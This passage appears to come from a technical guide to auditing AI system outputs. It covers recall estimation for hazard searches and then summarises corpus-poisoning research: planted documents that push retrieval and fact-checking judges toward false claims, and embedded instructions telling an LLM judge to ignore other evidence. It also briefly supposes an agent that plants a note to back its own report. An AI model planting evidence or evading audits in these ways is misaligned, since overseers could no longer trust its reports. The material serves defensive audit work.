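Searchers' impressions of how much they found are a poor substitute for an estimate. The earlier example of overconfident lawyers and paralegals comes from Blair and Maron (1985), *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*. The collection held just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, for the defence of a large corporate lawsuit. Two lawyers wrote 51 information requests, and two paralegals turned them into keyword queries for STAIRS, an IBM search system. The lawyers read the results and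 asked for changes until they stated in writing that they were satisfied, which meant they believed they had more than 75% of the relevant documents.

Blair and Maron then drew random samples from parts of the unretrieved documents that they expected to be rich in relevant ones. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing where they came from. Over the 40 requests measured, precision averaged 79%, while recall averaged 20% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. These recall figures are maximums, because any relevant documents in the unsampled parts would lower them.

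The lawyers saw only the search results, most of which were relevant, so they had little reason to suspect that anything was missing. Much of what they missed used different words from their queries. When they searched for documents about an accident, they used the word "accident", but people who might be to blame for it wrote about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". In another search, Blair and Maron spent more than 40 hours tracing one device through five different names, and stopped only because they ran out of time.

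The 20% figure doesn't carry over to hybrid search, which doesn't require a passage to contain every query word. STAIRS users often narrowed a large result by requiring more words, and each added word also removed relevant documents. The lawyers' misplaced confidence is more likely to carry over, since an auditor also sees only what the search returns.

Later work on litigation found that losses build up when one step feeds the next. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, give an example in which keywords find 70% of the relevant documents, software keeps 80% of those, and human reviewers recognise 75% of the ones the software kept. Overall recall is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%. Grossman and Cormack complain that suppliers often report only the software's recall.

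Reviewers also need a rule for when to stop, commonly after 50 or 200 irrelevant documents in a row. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) cites studies showing that this rule often gives low recall or saves little work. In an audit of AI answers, a long run of harmless ones may only mean that the reviewer has found all the hazards of one kind, and other kinds may remain.

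### The elusion test

Elusion is the share of unreturned items that are relevant. The auditor estimates it by reading a random sample of the unreturned items.

Suppose the health assistant's store has grown to 105,000 answers. The search returned 5,000, and reviewers confirmed 200 hazards among them. The auditor draws 300 of the other 100,000 at random and finds no hazard. If a share p of the unreturned answers is hazardous, the chance of such a clean sample is

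(1 − p)^300

This probability falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on elusion is about 1%, or 1,000 answers. (For any clean sample of n items, the bound is roughly 3/n.) With 200 hazards found and up to 1,000 missed, recall could be as low as 200/1,200, or 17%.

Finding no hazards in the sample does not show that recall was 100%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) warns that drawing this conclusion rewards auditors for using small samples, which are less likely to include a missed item. If the search had missed 200 hazards, so that true recall was 50%, a sample of 300 would still contain no hazards 55% of the time, and a sample of 100 would contain none 82% of the time.

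The table shows what a larger clean sample would establish, at a minute per answer.

| Sample with no hazards | Reading time | Hazards missed, at most | Recall, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5 hours | 1,000 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 300 | 40% |
| 3,000 | 50 hours | 100 | 67% |
| 6,000 | 100 hours | 50 | 80% |
| 13,500 | 225 hours | 22 | 90% |

The recall column also depends on how many hazards the search found, so a precise estimate of elusion can still leave recall very uncertain. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" among litigators on samples of 2,399 documents, which estimate elusion to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. A sample of that size with no hazards in it would limit the missed hazards here to about 125. If the search had found 200 hazards, recall would be at least 62%, but if it had found 20, recall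 could be as low as 14%.

When the sample does contain hazards, the interval's accuracy depends on the formula the auditor uses. Webber simulated searches like those in litigation and found that the formula then in use, a normal approximation, gave 95% intervals that contained the true recall only 86% of the time. He recommends a Bayesian method, the beta-binomial with a half prior, whose intervals contained it 95% of the time. Those intervals were still wide, averaging 28 percentage points.

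Webber also recalculated the results of a 2009 legal search exercise at TREC, a series of evaluations founded by the US standards agency NIST. One team's estimated recall was 78%, with an interval from 45% to 93%, whereas the normal approximation gave an upper end of 107%.

An auditor can also spoil a valid test by repeating it. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) describes a common practice in which reviewers sample the unread documents, resume searching if they find anything relevant, and test again until a sample is clean. Each repeat adds another chance of getting a clean sample by luck. With 200 hazards missed and samples of 300, there is a 91% chance that at least one of three samples will be clean, even if the searching in between finds nothing. It is safer to finish searching, draw one last sample of a size fixed in advance, and report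 the result, whatever it is.

### Stratified sampling for rare hazards

A random sample of mostly harmless answers is an inefficient way to look for rare hazards. The auditor can instead divide the unreturned answers into groups, or strata, and sample more heavily where hazards are likely. The estimated number missed is the sum over the groups of

group size × hazards in its sample / sample size

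Suppose 100 hazards remain, and 90 of them are among 5,000 answers that mention a medicine and a quantity. The other 10 are scattered through 95,000 answers. The table compares two ways to read 3,000 answers.

| Design | Hazards the sample should contain | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 from all 100,000 | 3 | about 57 |
| 1,500 from each group | 27 | about 29 |

Stratifying halves the standard error, and the health service can correct 27 dangerous answers instead of three.

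However, it doesn't improve the guarantee. A clean sample of 1,500 from the larger group still allows about 190 hazards there, more than the 100 allowed by a clean sample of 3,000 from the whole. The auditor chose the groups by guessing where hazards would be, and can test that guess only by sampling the supposedly safe group. A stratified sample that skips that group gives an upper limit on recall, as Blair and Maron's did.

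### Capture–recapture

Capture–recapture requires no reading beyond the search results. Biologists use it to count animals by marking some, releasing them, and checking how many in a second catch carry marks. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, apply it to two people searching the same literature. If A and B search independently, the estimated total is

N = N_A × N_B / N_AB

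where N_A and N_B are the numbers each found and N_AB is the number both found.

Suppose keyword search finds 80 hazards, semantic search finds 100, and 40 of these appear in both sets. Semantic search then found half of the hazards that keyword search found. If it also found half of all hazards, the total is 80 × 100 / 40 = 200. Together the two searches found 140 different hazards, so their estimated combined recall is 140 / 200, or 70%.

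Webster and Kemp also calculate the average number missed and its spread. The average is

(N_A − N_AB + 1) × (N_B − N_AB + 1) / (N_AB − 2)

which gives 41 × 61 / 38, or about 66, with a standard deviation of 19. Two standard deviations either side would put recall between about 57% and 83%.

That range accounts for chance, but not for error from the formula's false assumption that every hazard is equally easy to find. An auditor would get the same counts of 80, 100 and 40 from each store below.

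| What the store contains | Total hazards | Estimated recall | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards that are all equally easy to find | 200 | 70% | 70% |
| The same 200, plus 200 subtle ones that neither method can find | 400 | 70% | 35% |
| Hazards for which each method finds what the other misses | 150 | 70% | 93% |

In the middle row, both methods tend to find the blatant cases, so their large overlap makes the search look more complete than it is. In the last row, keyword search finds the unusual drug names and semantic search finds the paraphrases, so their small overlap makes a thorough search look incomplete.

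Hybrid retrieval probably has both problems, because its two methods have some different weaknesses and some shared ones. For example, both can miss converted units and omitted warnings. The three counts aren't enough to tell which effect is larger. A low recall estimate is therefore a good reason to search more, but a high one is weak evidence that the search is complete.

Bron and colleagues use a related formula, Chao's estimator, with an ensemble of classifiers to decide when a document review can stop. Their rule did well in simulations on several collections. Running more searches gives the auditor more information about overlap, but the auditor can't use overlap counts to detect a kind of hazard that every search misses.

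Replacing one of the searches with a random sample removes the main assumption, because every hazard then has the same chance of entering the sample. METR did this when it traced random board messages to their transcripts. If hazards are rare, though, the sample must be large to include enough of them. Lewis and colleagues calculated that showing at least 80% recall with 95% confidence requires a random sample containing at least 14 relevant items, all of which the search must have found. If 0.04% of answers were hazardous, the auditor would have to read about 35,000 answers to find 14 hazards.

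### Planted test items

When real hazardous answers are too rare to sample, the auditor can plant invented ones. A colleague who hasn't seen the queries writes, say, 50 in the assistant's style and adds them to a copy of the store. The auditor then runs the whole procedure on the copy and counts how many planted answers the search returns and how many the judge labels hazardous.

If the 50 planted items were a random sample of the real hazards, finding 45 of them would support a recall of at least 80% with 95% confidence, by Lewis and colleagues' calculation. They are not a random sample, so the result applies only to hazards like them. Someone who thinks of "8 g" but not of "two tablets every three hours" will plant items that are easy to find, and even experts predict wording poorly, as the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study did. Complaints and incident reports are a better source of items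 than imagination. The items should also vary in language, units and length, and some should be dangerous only because of what the patient said earlier.

A poor result is more informative than a good one. If the search returns none of the planted tool calls, someone probably left tool events out of the index, and the auditor can fix that before reading anything. If it returns all 50, the set-up works, but real hazards may still be harder to find than the planted ones.

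### Test sets with incomplete labels

Auditors often choose a search method by its score on a labelled test set. When the collection is large, people usually label only the documents that earlier systems retrieved, and the scoring counts the rest as irrelevant.

The capture–recapture example shows how unfair this can be. Keyword search found 80 hazards and semantic search found 100, with 40 found by both. If reviewers had labelled only the 80 from keyword search, keyword search would score 100% recall. Semantic search would score 50% (40/80), and the other 60 hazards it found would count as false alarms.

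Organisers can reduce the problem by also sampling documents that no system retrieved. TREC's legal exercises did this, but only sparsely. Each relevant document in a sparse sample represents many unread ones, so finding one more or one fewer can change the estimate substantially.

An auditor comparing methods should label the top results of each method and a random sample of what none of them returned. If a method is added later, the auditor should label its top results too before comparing its score with the others.

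### CoverSynth

Another way to get labels is to start from a passage and write a question that it answers. The relevant passage is then known before any system searches for it. Sharma, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *CoverSynth*, automate this for company documents:

1. Language models label the concepts in each passage, and software groups related passages.
2. A model writes a question from one or more passages and quotes the supporting text.
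3. A program checks that each quote occurs word for word in its source.
4. Other model checks test whether the quotes answer the question and whether all of them are needed.
5. The system also alters some questions so that the documents can't answer them, for example by adding a false premise.

The generator spreads its questions across topics and types of user. On the five collections tested, existing test sets left 31% to 59% of topic groups without a question, and CoverSynth left 0% to 18%.

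The generated questions were also harder for search systems. The researchers tested nine systems (keyword, semantic and hybrid search, and six AI agents) on two collections that had both human-written and generated questions. The abstract mentions twelve systems, but the detailed comparison covers nine. On RepLiQA, a set of fictional company policies, all nine cited every relevant document for 118 of 130 human-written questions (91%), but for only 12 of 100 generated ones. On TechQA, a set of IBM support notes, they did so for 75 of 150 human-written questions and 23 of 100 generated ones.

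The next table gives the average share of relevant documents that the three ordinary searches found. Each returned ten passages, and the hybrid search used reciprocal rank fusion with k = 60.

| Search | RepLiQA, human | RepLiQA, generated | TechQA, human | TechQA, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword (BM25) | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Semantic | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Hybrid | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

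An auditor who had tested only the human RepLiQA questions could have concluded that any of these searches was nearly perfect. On the generated questions, hybrid search led by seven points on RepLiQA but by only one on TechQA.

A harder test isn't necessarily more realistic. Of the 100 generated RepLiQA questions, 72 needed more than one document, while each human question had a single labelled passage. CoverSynth also has a question rewritten when it shares too many words with its source, which puts keyword search at a disadvantage. An auditor looking up batch numbers would want test questions that share words with the source.

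The labels have gaps too. Another model, given only the labelled passages, answered between 70% and 97% of the questions correctly, depending on the collection. On a collection of legal documents with many near-duplicates, about a third of the questions it got right could also be answered from other, unlabelled passages. A search that returned one of those passages would get no credit, so starting from a passage doesn't fully solve incomplete labelling.

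CoverSynth suits claim checking, where the auditor wants to know whether a search can find the right leaflet. It is less useful for hazard search, because the auditor doesn't know in advance which hazards a store contains, and a generated question can't reveal them.

### When the judge is wrong

All these estimates count what a judge recognised as hazardous, and a single recall figure doesn't show how much judges disagree. Grossman and Cormack write that if one expert read an entire collection and was scored against a second expert's judgements, the first would reach about 65% recall and 65% precision. A majority vote of three experts might reach 75% on both. Blair and Maron's lawyers were almost perfectly consistent when they unknowingly judged the same documents again, but they could have repeated their mistakes.

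Reviewers should not know which answers the search returned, or they may expect the rest to be harmless. Grossman and Cormack compare reviewers who know the earlier verdicts to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up the answers from its questioner.

A model can judge 3,000 sampled answers far faster than a person, but hazards are so rare that its false alarms can greatly inflate the estimate. Suppose 100 hazards remain among 100,000 answers, and the model flags 80% of hazards and 1% of harmless answers. The sample would contain about three hazards, and the model would flag two or three of them along with about 30 harmless answers. Counting all 32 or so flags as hazards would give an estimate of more than 1,000 missed hazards instead of 100.

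The standard correction is

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (recognition rate − false alarm rate)

With the exact rates, this gives the correct result of about 100. But if the auditor assumed a false alarm rate of 0.9% instead of 1%, the result would be about 230, and at 1.1% it would be negative. Few auditors know the rate that precisely. A person can read the 32 flagged answers in about half an hour and remove the false alarms.

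The estimate must also account for hazards the model failed to flag. If the model flags only 80% of the hazards it reads, there could be as many as about 125 missed hazards after a clean sample of 3,000, instead of 100. The auditor should measure this rate on hazards that people found, because using those the model found itself would overstate it. If the search ranks the sixteen-tablet answer low and the model labels it harmless, the elusion test will miss it for the same reason the search did, so a person should also read some of the answers the model labelled harmless.

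A judge can also miss a hazard by wrongly rejecting an answer that the search returned. An elusion test doesn't cover these errors, so the auditor needs a second sample drawn from the rejected answers. If search results and verdicts are recorded separately, as in claim checking, the auditor can tell whether the search or the judge missed each hazard.

### What an audit should report

A recall figure means little unless another person can see how the auditor obtained it. This is the minimum to report for a hazard search, with invented entries for the health assistant.

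| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Collection | All 105,000 answers from January to June, in every language, with the patients' messages; conversations that patients deleted are missing |
| Queries | The full text of 30 hazard queries and every exact search, including those that found nothing |
| Versions | Embedding model, tokeniser, search software, judge model and its prompt, with dates |
| Cut-offs | First 100 results from each method for each query; reviewers read the union of 5,000 answers and confirmed 200 hazards |
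| Sample | 3,000 of the 100,000 unreturned answers, drawn at random after the search ended; size fixed beforehand; no earlier samples; no hazards found |
| Interval | At most about 100 hazards among the unreturned answers, with 95% confidence; recall at least 67% if reviewers made no mistakes |
| Judge error | Reviewers who did not know which answers were planted recognised 45 of 50 planted hazards; if they recognise 90% of real ones too, the minimum recall falls to about 60% |

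## How the search can be manipulated

Most of the search failures described so far are accidents, but people can also cause them on purpose. A company might want an auditor to find support for a claim about its painkiller, and whoever is responsible for a dangerous answer might prefer that nobody finds it. Such people could have any of three aims:

- making planted evidence appear in the results
- pushing real evidence out of the results
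- wording an output so that an audit query misses it

The first two usually involve corpus poisoning, adding documents to a searched collection so that chosen queries return them. The third requires only control over the output's content. Researchers have mostly studied corpus poisoning in systems where a language model answers questions from retrieved documents. Claim checking works in much the same way, with a judge in place of the answering model.

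### Planted documents on a security forum

In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) tested whether hybrid retrieval keeps planted documents out of the results. The main collection was 67,941 questions and answers from a security forum. Each attack planted a pair of documents designed to have embeddings close to a target query's, and the pair counted as retrieved if both documents appeared in the top five results.

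Semantic search alone returned the pair in 19 of 50 attacks (38%). Hybrid search, which averaged normalised keyword and semantic scores, returned it in none of them, whether semantic search had 30%, 50% or 70% of the weight. No successes in 50 attacks is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

Thornton then tried attacks aimed at both methods and reports that 20% to 44% succeeded against hybrid search. That range isn't comparable with the 38%, because to count as a success, an attack also had to be stealthy, with its planted documents appearing for fewer than 30% of harmless queries. The table lists the two measures separately.

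| Attack aimed at | Collection | Search | Pair retrieved | Retrieved and stealthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic search | Forum, 67,941 documents | Semantic | 38% of 50 | 6% |
| Semantic search | Forum, 67,941 documents | Hybrid | 0% of 50 | 0% |
| Both methods | Forum sample, 2,000 documents | Hybrid | 100% of 25 | 20% to 44% |
| Semantic search | Wikipedia sample, 2,000 documents | Semantic or hybrid | 100% of 25 | 0% |

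On both measures, joint attacks, which target both keyword and semantic search, did better against hybrid search than the simpler attacks did against semantic search alone. The results don't establish Thornton's conclusion that hybrid retrieval still makes a knowledgeable attacker's job significantly harder, because the joint attacks weren't tested against semantic search alone. The joint attacks also had an easier target, since fewer real posts competed for the top places in a sample of 2,000, so their success rate on the full forum could be lower.

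The joint attacks met both criteria most often (44%) when semantic search had 30% of the weight, and least often (20%) when it had 70%. The simpler attacks failed at every weight tested. Thornton also recommends giving semantic search no more than half the weight, but based on these results, an auditor has no security reason to go below the 60% to 70% that works well in ordinary searches.

The 0% for Wikipedia is due only to the attacks' lack of stealth, as their documents also appeared for more than 90% of harmless queries on average. Every search, including hybrid search, returned the planted pair in all 25 trials. Stealth matters to an attacker who wants to go unnoticed for months, but an auditor checking a single claim would still receive the planted documents.

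Hybrid search probably didn't help on Wikipedia because the target queries were about subjects that few encyclopedia articles discuss, such as bypassing a company's login system. Keyword search therefore had little real material to rank above the planted documents. Nine earlier trials on all 96,561 articles also returned the pair every time, so the small sample isn't the whole explanation.

### Documents that repeat the query

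In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a cruder attack, in which the planted documents repeat the whole query. One of their collections was SciFact, so the test is close to claim checking. They tested 300 claims one at a time, adding five planted documents for each claim to the collection's 5,183 abstracts.

Planting a single document was enough to put it in the hybrid search's top ten for every claim. With five planted documents, nDCG@10 fell from 0.465 to 0.183. On NFCorpus, a nutrition collection, planted documents reached the top ten for 91% of queries, and nDCG@10 fell from 0.267 to 0.160.

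The drop on SciFact is about what would be expected if the five planted documents took the first five places. A real abstract pushed from first place to sixth keeps 36% of its contribution to the score, and 36% of 0.465 is 0.17. The share of claims with a relevant abstract in the top ten fell much less, from 66% to 55%. An auditor who reads ten results would still see real evidence for most of the claims that had it before, but a judge given only five passages might receive only planted text.

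This also suggests that auditors can defend against planted documents pushing out real evidence simply by reading further down the list of results. Five planted documents can fill a list of five but take up only 5% of a list of 100. The attacker would have to plant many more documents to hide the real evidence, but the auditor would have to spend more time reading.

The hybrid search in this study was weak by current standards. Its semantic half used latent semantic analysis, an older method that derives embeddings from which words occur together. Before any poisoning, BM25 alone scored 0.662 on SciFact, compared with 0.465 for the hybrid.

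Sung and colleagues tested a modern embedding model, BGE-small, separately. It also returned a planted document for every SciFact claim, and its nDCG@10 fell from 0.713 to 0.27. They didn't merge its results with BM25's, but a hybrid of the two would very likely return planted documents too, because BM25 returned them for every claim and reciprocal rank fusion ranks documents higher when they appear on both lists.

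### When hybrid retrieval keeps planted documents out

The two studies tested different kinds of document, which may explain why their results on hybrid retrieval seem to conflict. The documents in Thornton's first attacks were close to the query in an embedding model but had no special advantage in keyword search, so real posts could outrank them. The documents in the second study match the query's words as well as its meaning, so both methods rank them highly and merging the rankings doesn't push them down. Thornton's joint attacks, which the hybrid search always returned, fit this explanation.

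The studies also define success differently. Thornton required two particular documents to appear in the first five results, while Sung and colleagues required any one of five to appear in the first ten. This may explain why hybrid search still kept the pair out in all 25 configurations tried when Thornton added some keywords to the planted documents.

Hybrid retrieval is therefore a useful defence against documents tuned only to an embedding model, but it offers little protection against a document that plainly states the claim being checked.

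Some newer embedding models are much harder to manipulate with planted documents. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, planted 50 documents in collections of up to millions of documents and counted the queries for which at least one planted document reached the first 20 results. The attacker had full access to the model but not to the test queries. Against Contriever, an older model, the attacks succeeded on 89% to 99.5% of queries, depending on the collection. Against Qwen3, a newer model built from a large language model, they succeeded on 0.3% to 11%, and against another, GTE, they never succeeded. The rate for Linq, also a newer model, reached 44% on one collection.

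For every pair of models, documents built against one worked on the other less than 1% of the time. Thornton found something similar in three small tests on a security vendor's documentation. Documents made for other collections never appeared, while those made with the vendor's own embedding model ranked first or second every time.

Keeping the embedding model secret may therefore help against this kind of attack. But Li and colleagues did not test attackers who first build an imitation of the target model, and their planted documents were mostly strings of unrelated word fragments. A readable page that repeats a claim doesn't need to exploit a flaw in any particular model, because a good search engine is supposed to rank such a page highly.

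Keeping the queries and software versions secret also conflicts with the need to report them. An auditor can deal with this by freezing the collection before the search and publishing those details afterwards.

### What planted evidence does to a verdict

A planted passage in the results does no harm if the judge rejects it. In *GPE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges fail to reject such passages. They gave two language models 638 claims about medicine, science, politics and other subjects, each with three evidence documents, and replaced none, one, two or all three of the documents with misleading ones.

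The most damaging replacements, on average, were real documents with an important fact changed, such as a drug dose or a date. The next table shows percentage accuracy with these altered documents for a single judgement and for STEEL, a method that assesses the evidence in several stages. An answer had to match one of six labels exactly, so accuracy was only about 50% even with genuine evidence.

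| Model and method | None altered | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, single judgement | 52.7 | 39.2 | 30.4 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, STEEL | 52.5 | 30.6 | 22.7 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.4, single judgement | 50.2 | 38.7 | 33.2 | 18.2 |
| GPT-5.4, STEEL | 53.9 | 32.9 | 17.1 | 6.3 |

When one document in three was altered, accuracy fell by 11 to 22 points. Each altered document replaced a genuine one, so the drop reflects both the planted evidence and the loss of genuine evidence.

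STEEL's extra stages gave worse results when only one or two documents were altered. They helped against a different attack, in which a document contains an instruction for the judge to ignore the other evidence. With two such documents, GPT-5.4's accuracy was 53.3% with STEEL and 7.5% with a single judgement. Wang and colleagues found no method that resisted every attack, so an auditor who tests a judge against planted instructions still knows little about how it handles an altered fact, such as a dose.

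Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, report that planted sentences making up 7.4% of a collection filled up to 35.2% of the places in the search results. The accuracy of their fact-checking system, measured by F1, fell by up to 47%. But they planted sentences only in the evidence used to train the model that judges claims, and tested it on clean evidence. The fall in F1 therefore measures the effect of training on contaminated evidence, which matters less to an auditor who uses a ready-made language model as the judge.

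### Why claim checking is exposed

None of these studies compared claim checking with other kinds of search, so the following argument is an inference from their results.

Corpus poisoning is easier when the attacker knows the query. Attackers usually have to guess what someone will type, but in claim checking the query is often the claim itself or a close rewording. Whoever writes the claim therefore largely knows the query in advance. The attacks on automated fact-checkers in *Fact2Fiction* (2025) rely on this knowledge, starting from the claim that the system will check.

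Rewording the claim slightly doesn't remove the advantage. For 162 of the longer SciFact claims, Sung and colleagues planted documents that shared only some of the claim's words. When a planted document contained two words chosen at random, about a fifth of the usable ones, it reached the hybrid top ten for 39.5% of claims. With four words, it did so for 89.5%. When the auditor expands "Up to 8 g a day is fine" into a full sentence about adults and paracetamol, the claim's author could easily guess the added words.

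People can distort the search results without targeting the audit. Suppose a company publishes twenty pages claiming that its capsules relieve migraine, and a health assistant reads them and repeats the claim. An auditor who searches the web for the assistant's sentence will find the company's pages, which appear to support it.

An agent can also write both the claim and some of the evidence. The office agent might save a note saying it had archived the old charts, then repeat the claim in its closing report. A search for evidence of the claim would find the note. As with altered transcripts, the auditor needs a record that the agent could not change.

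The risk of manipulation depends on whether someone with an interest in the claim can add documents to the evidence collection. The capsule company cannot add to a fixed set of leaflets obtained from the medicines regulator, so knowing every query would not help it manipulate the search.

### Outputs that an audit query misses

In a hazard search, the auditor can keep the queries private, but the search still depends on the wording of the outputs. Li and colleagues tested the effect of wording by changing the queries. On short web searches, replacing one word with a synonym lowered nDCG@10 by 22% to 27% across the eight embedding models, and paraphrasing lowered it by 13% to 20%. On a collection whose queries averaged almost 18 words, paraphrasing lowered it by only about 3%. A full description of a hazard may therefore be less sensitive to wording than a query of two or three words.

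An output can also become harder to find without anyone intending it. If the health service blocks every answer containing "8 g", the remaining dangerous answers will express the dose differently. Repeating the old search would then return nothing, even if patients still received the same advice. So when the operator knows the query, a fall in the number of hits is weak evidence that a hazard has become rarer.

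The auditor can withhold some queries from the operator and search text that the AI system didn't write, such as patients' messages. A random sample, as in an elusion test, is the best check because an output's wording doesn't affect whether it is sampled.

### Controlling the sources

The most direct defence against corpus poisoning is to control who can add documents. For paracetamol, the auditor can obtain the leaflets from the regulator or the manufacturers and record a checksum for each file, a short code that changes if the file does. Comparing checksums before the audit would reveal even a change from "eight tablets" to "sixteen", which a search or a judge could easily miss.

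Even well-known sources can be manipulated. Qazi and colleagues used collections of web reports for their tests, rather than curated encyclopedias, because encyclopedias have editors. But they cite earlier work showing that an attacker could insert content into large web datasets and copies of Wikipedia for under $60.

Controlling the sources reduces coverage, so more claims will be judged "not enough evidence". The auditor could search the wider web for only those claims and report the two sets of verdicts separately.

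### Filtering the results

When outsiders can add documents, the auditor can try to remove suspicious ones from the results. Sung and colleagues tested a filter that rejects any document containing too many of the query's words, with rare words counting for more. At a threshold of 95%, it removed every document that repeated the full query. On SciFact without planted documents, it lowered nDCG@10 only from 0.465 to 0.440, but on NFCorpus, where queries are short, it halved the score, from 0.267 to 0.134.

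The filter did much worse against documents that shared only four words with the query. At the same threshold, these documents still reached the top ten for 78% of SciFact claims. Lowering the threshold to 40% reduced that share to 5.3%, but it also cut nDCG@10 on the clean collection to 0.082, which made the search almost useless.

An overlap filter is particularly unsuitable for claim checking because the best evidence for a true claim may use nearly the same words. If the assistant says that patients can take paracetamol with or without food, the filter might reject the NHS page because its wording is too similar to the claim.

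Maximal marginal relevance, which Ullrich and Drchal used to avoid near-copies, didn't reduce how often planted documents reached the top ten either, though nDCG@10 on the poisoned SciFact collection rose from 0.183 to 0.234.

Qazi and colleagues' filter takes 20 retrieved sentences and discards the ten whose embeddings and vocabulary are least like the others'. It removed 70% to 86% of the planted sentences, whereas discarding ten at random would have removed about half. An existing filter, RAGDefender, removed only 27% to 38%, although its developers had reported 94% detection accuracy against less natural text.

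On clean collections, the new filter changed F1 by at most 0.012, which is within the variation between runs. That average could hide a serious loss in a medical audit. If most of the 20 sentences give the usual limit of 4 g, the separate warning for patients under 50 kg may be an outlier. Genuine sentences also become outliers when most of the sentences are planted. It would be safer for the filter to mark sentences for review than to delete them.

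Qazi and colleagues also didn't test an attacker who knows about the filter. *ProGRank* (2026), which proposes a defence based on signals from the search model, cites tests in which many defences worked less well against attacks adapted to them.

### Chunking and reranking

Splitting documents into passages and reranking them can weaken attacks designed for simpler systems. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three earlier attacks on question-answering systems. When the systems used search alone, they gave the attacker's chosen answer to 84–96% of questions. Adding splitting and a reranker reduced this to 12–37%.

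Splitting documents into passages can weaken an attack by separating the parts of a planted document that made it match the query. Reranking can also weaken an attack, because rerankers prefer passages that answer the question by themselves. But an attack that Nie and colleagues designed for the whole process still succeeded on 89% to 96% of questions. Four existing defences reduced the success rate to between 65% and 86%.

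Smaller passages helped somewhat. With 128-character passages, the new attack's success rate fell to 80% to 86%, or 70% to 77% when the system embedded the whole document before splitting it. But passages that short hold only about 20 words, so splitting could easily separate a dose from the weight condition that goes with it. An auditor has good reasons to split documents and use a reranker, but can't rely on either to remove a fluent passage that directly supports a false claim.

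### Varying the queries and watching the results

An attack prepared for one query may not work on a different one. *SilentRetrieval* (2026), a study of another poisoning attack, attributes 43.5% of the attack's failures to rewordings of the query that changed the search results. This figure doesn't show how often rewording stops an attack, because it covers only the attacks that failed.

Queries that don't come from the claim, such as the earlier one about the maximum daily dose, share fewer words with documents that repeat the claim, and the claim's author has to guess what those queries will be. But a reworded query can miss real evidence, as the synonym tests show, so the auditor should run these queries in addition to the original one and read all the results. Each extra query adds reading time and may return planted documents.

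Several queries also allow a comparison. Thornton proposes a score for each document:

sensitive retrievals / (sensitive retrievals + harmless retrievals)

A document that appears in the results for nine sensitive queries and one harmless query scores 0.9. A score near 1 may mean that someone wrote the document to appear for the sensitive queries.

At a setting that raised fewer than ten false alarms per collection, the score identified 67% of the planted documents in the Wikipedia collection but only 17% in the security forum collection. The Wikipedia result is hard to explain, because the planted documents there also appeared in the results for most harmless queries, which should have lowered their scores. Thornton describes these detection results as exploratory.

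Genuine documents can score highly too. For example, a product summary's section on liver damage should appear in searches about overdoses but not in searches about capsules. A high score is therefore a better reason to check a document's source and the date it was added than to remove it automatically. The auditor also needs a log of past searches, or enough harmless test queries to make the comparison meaningful.
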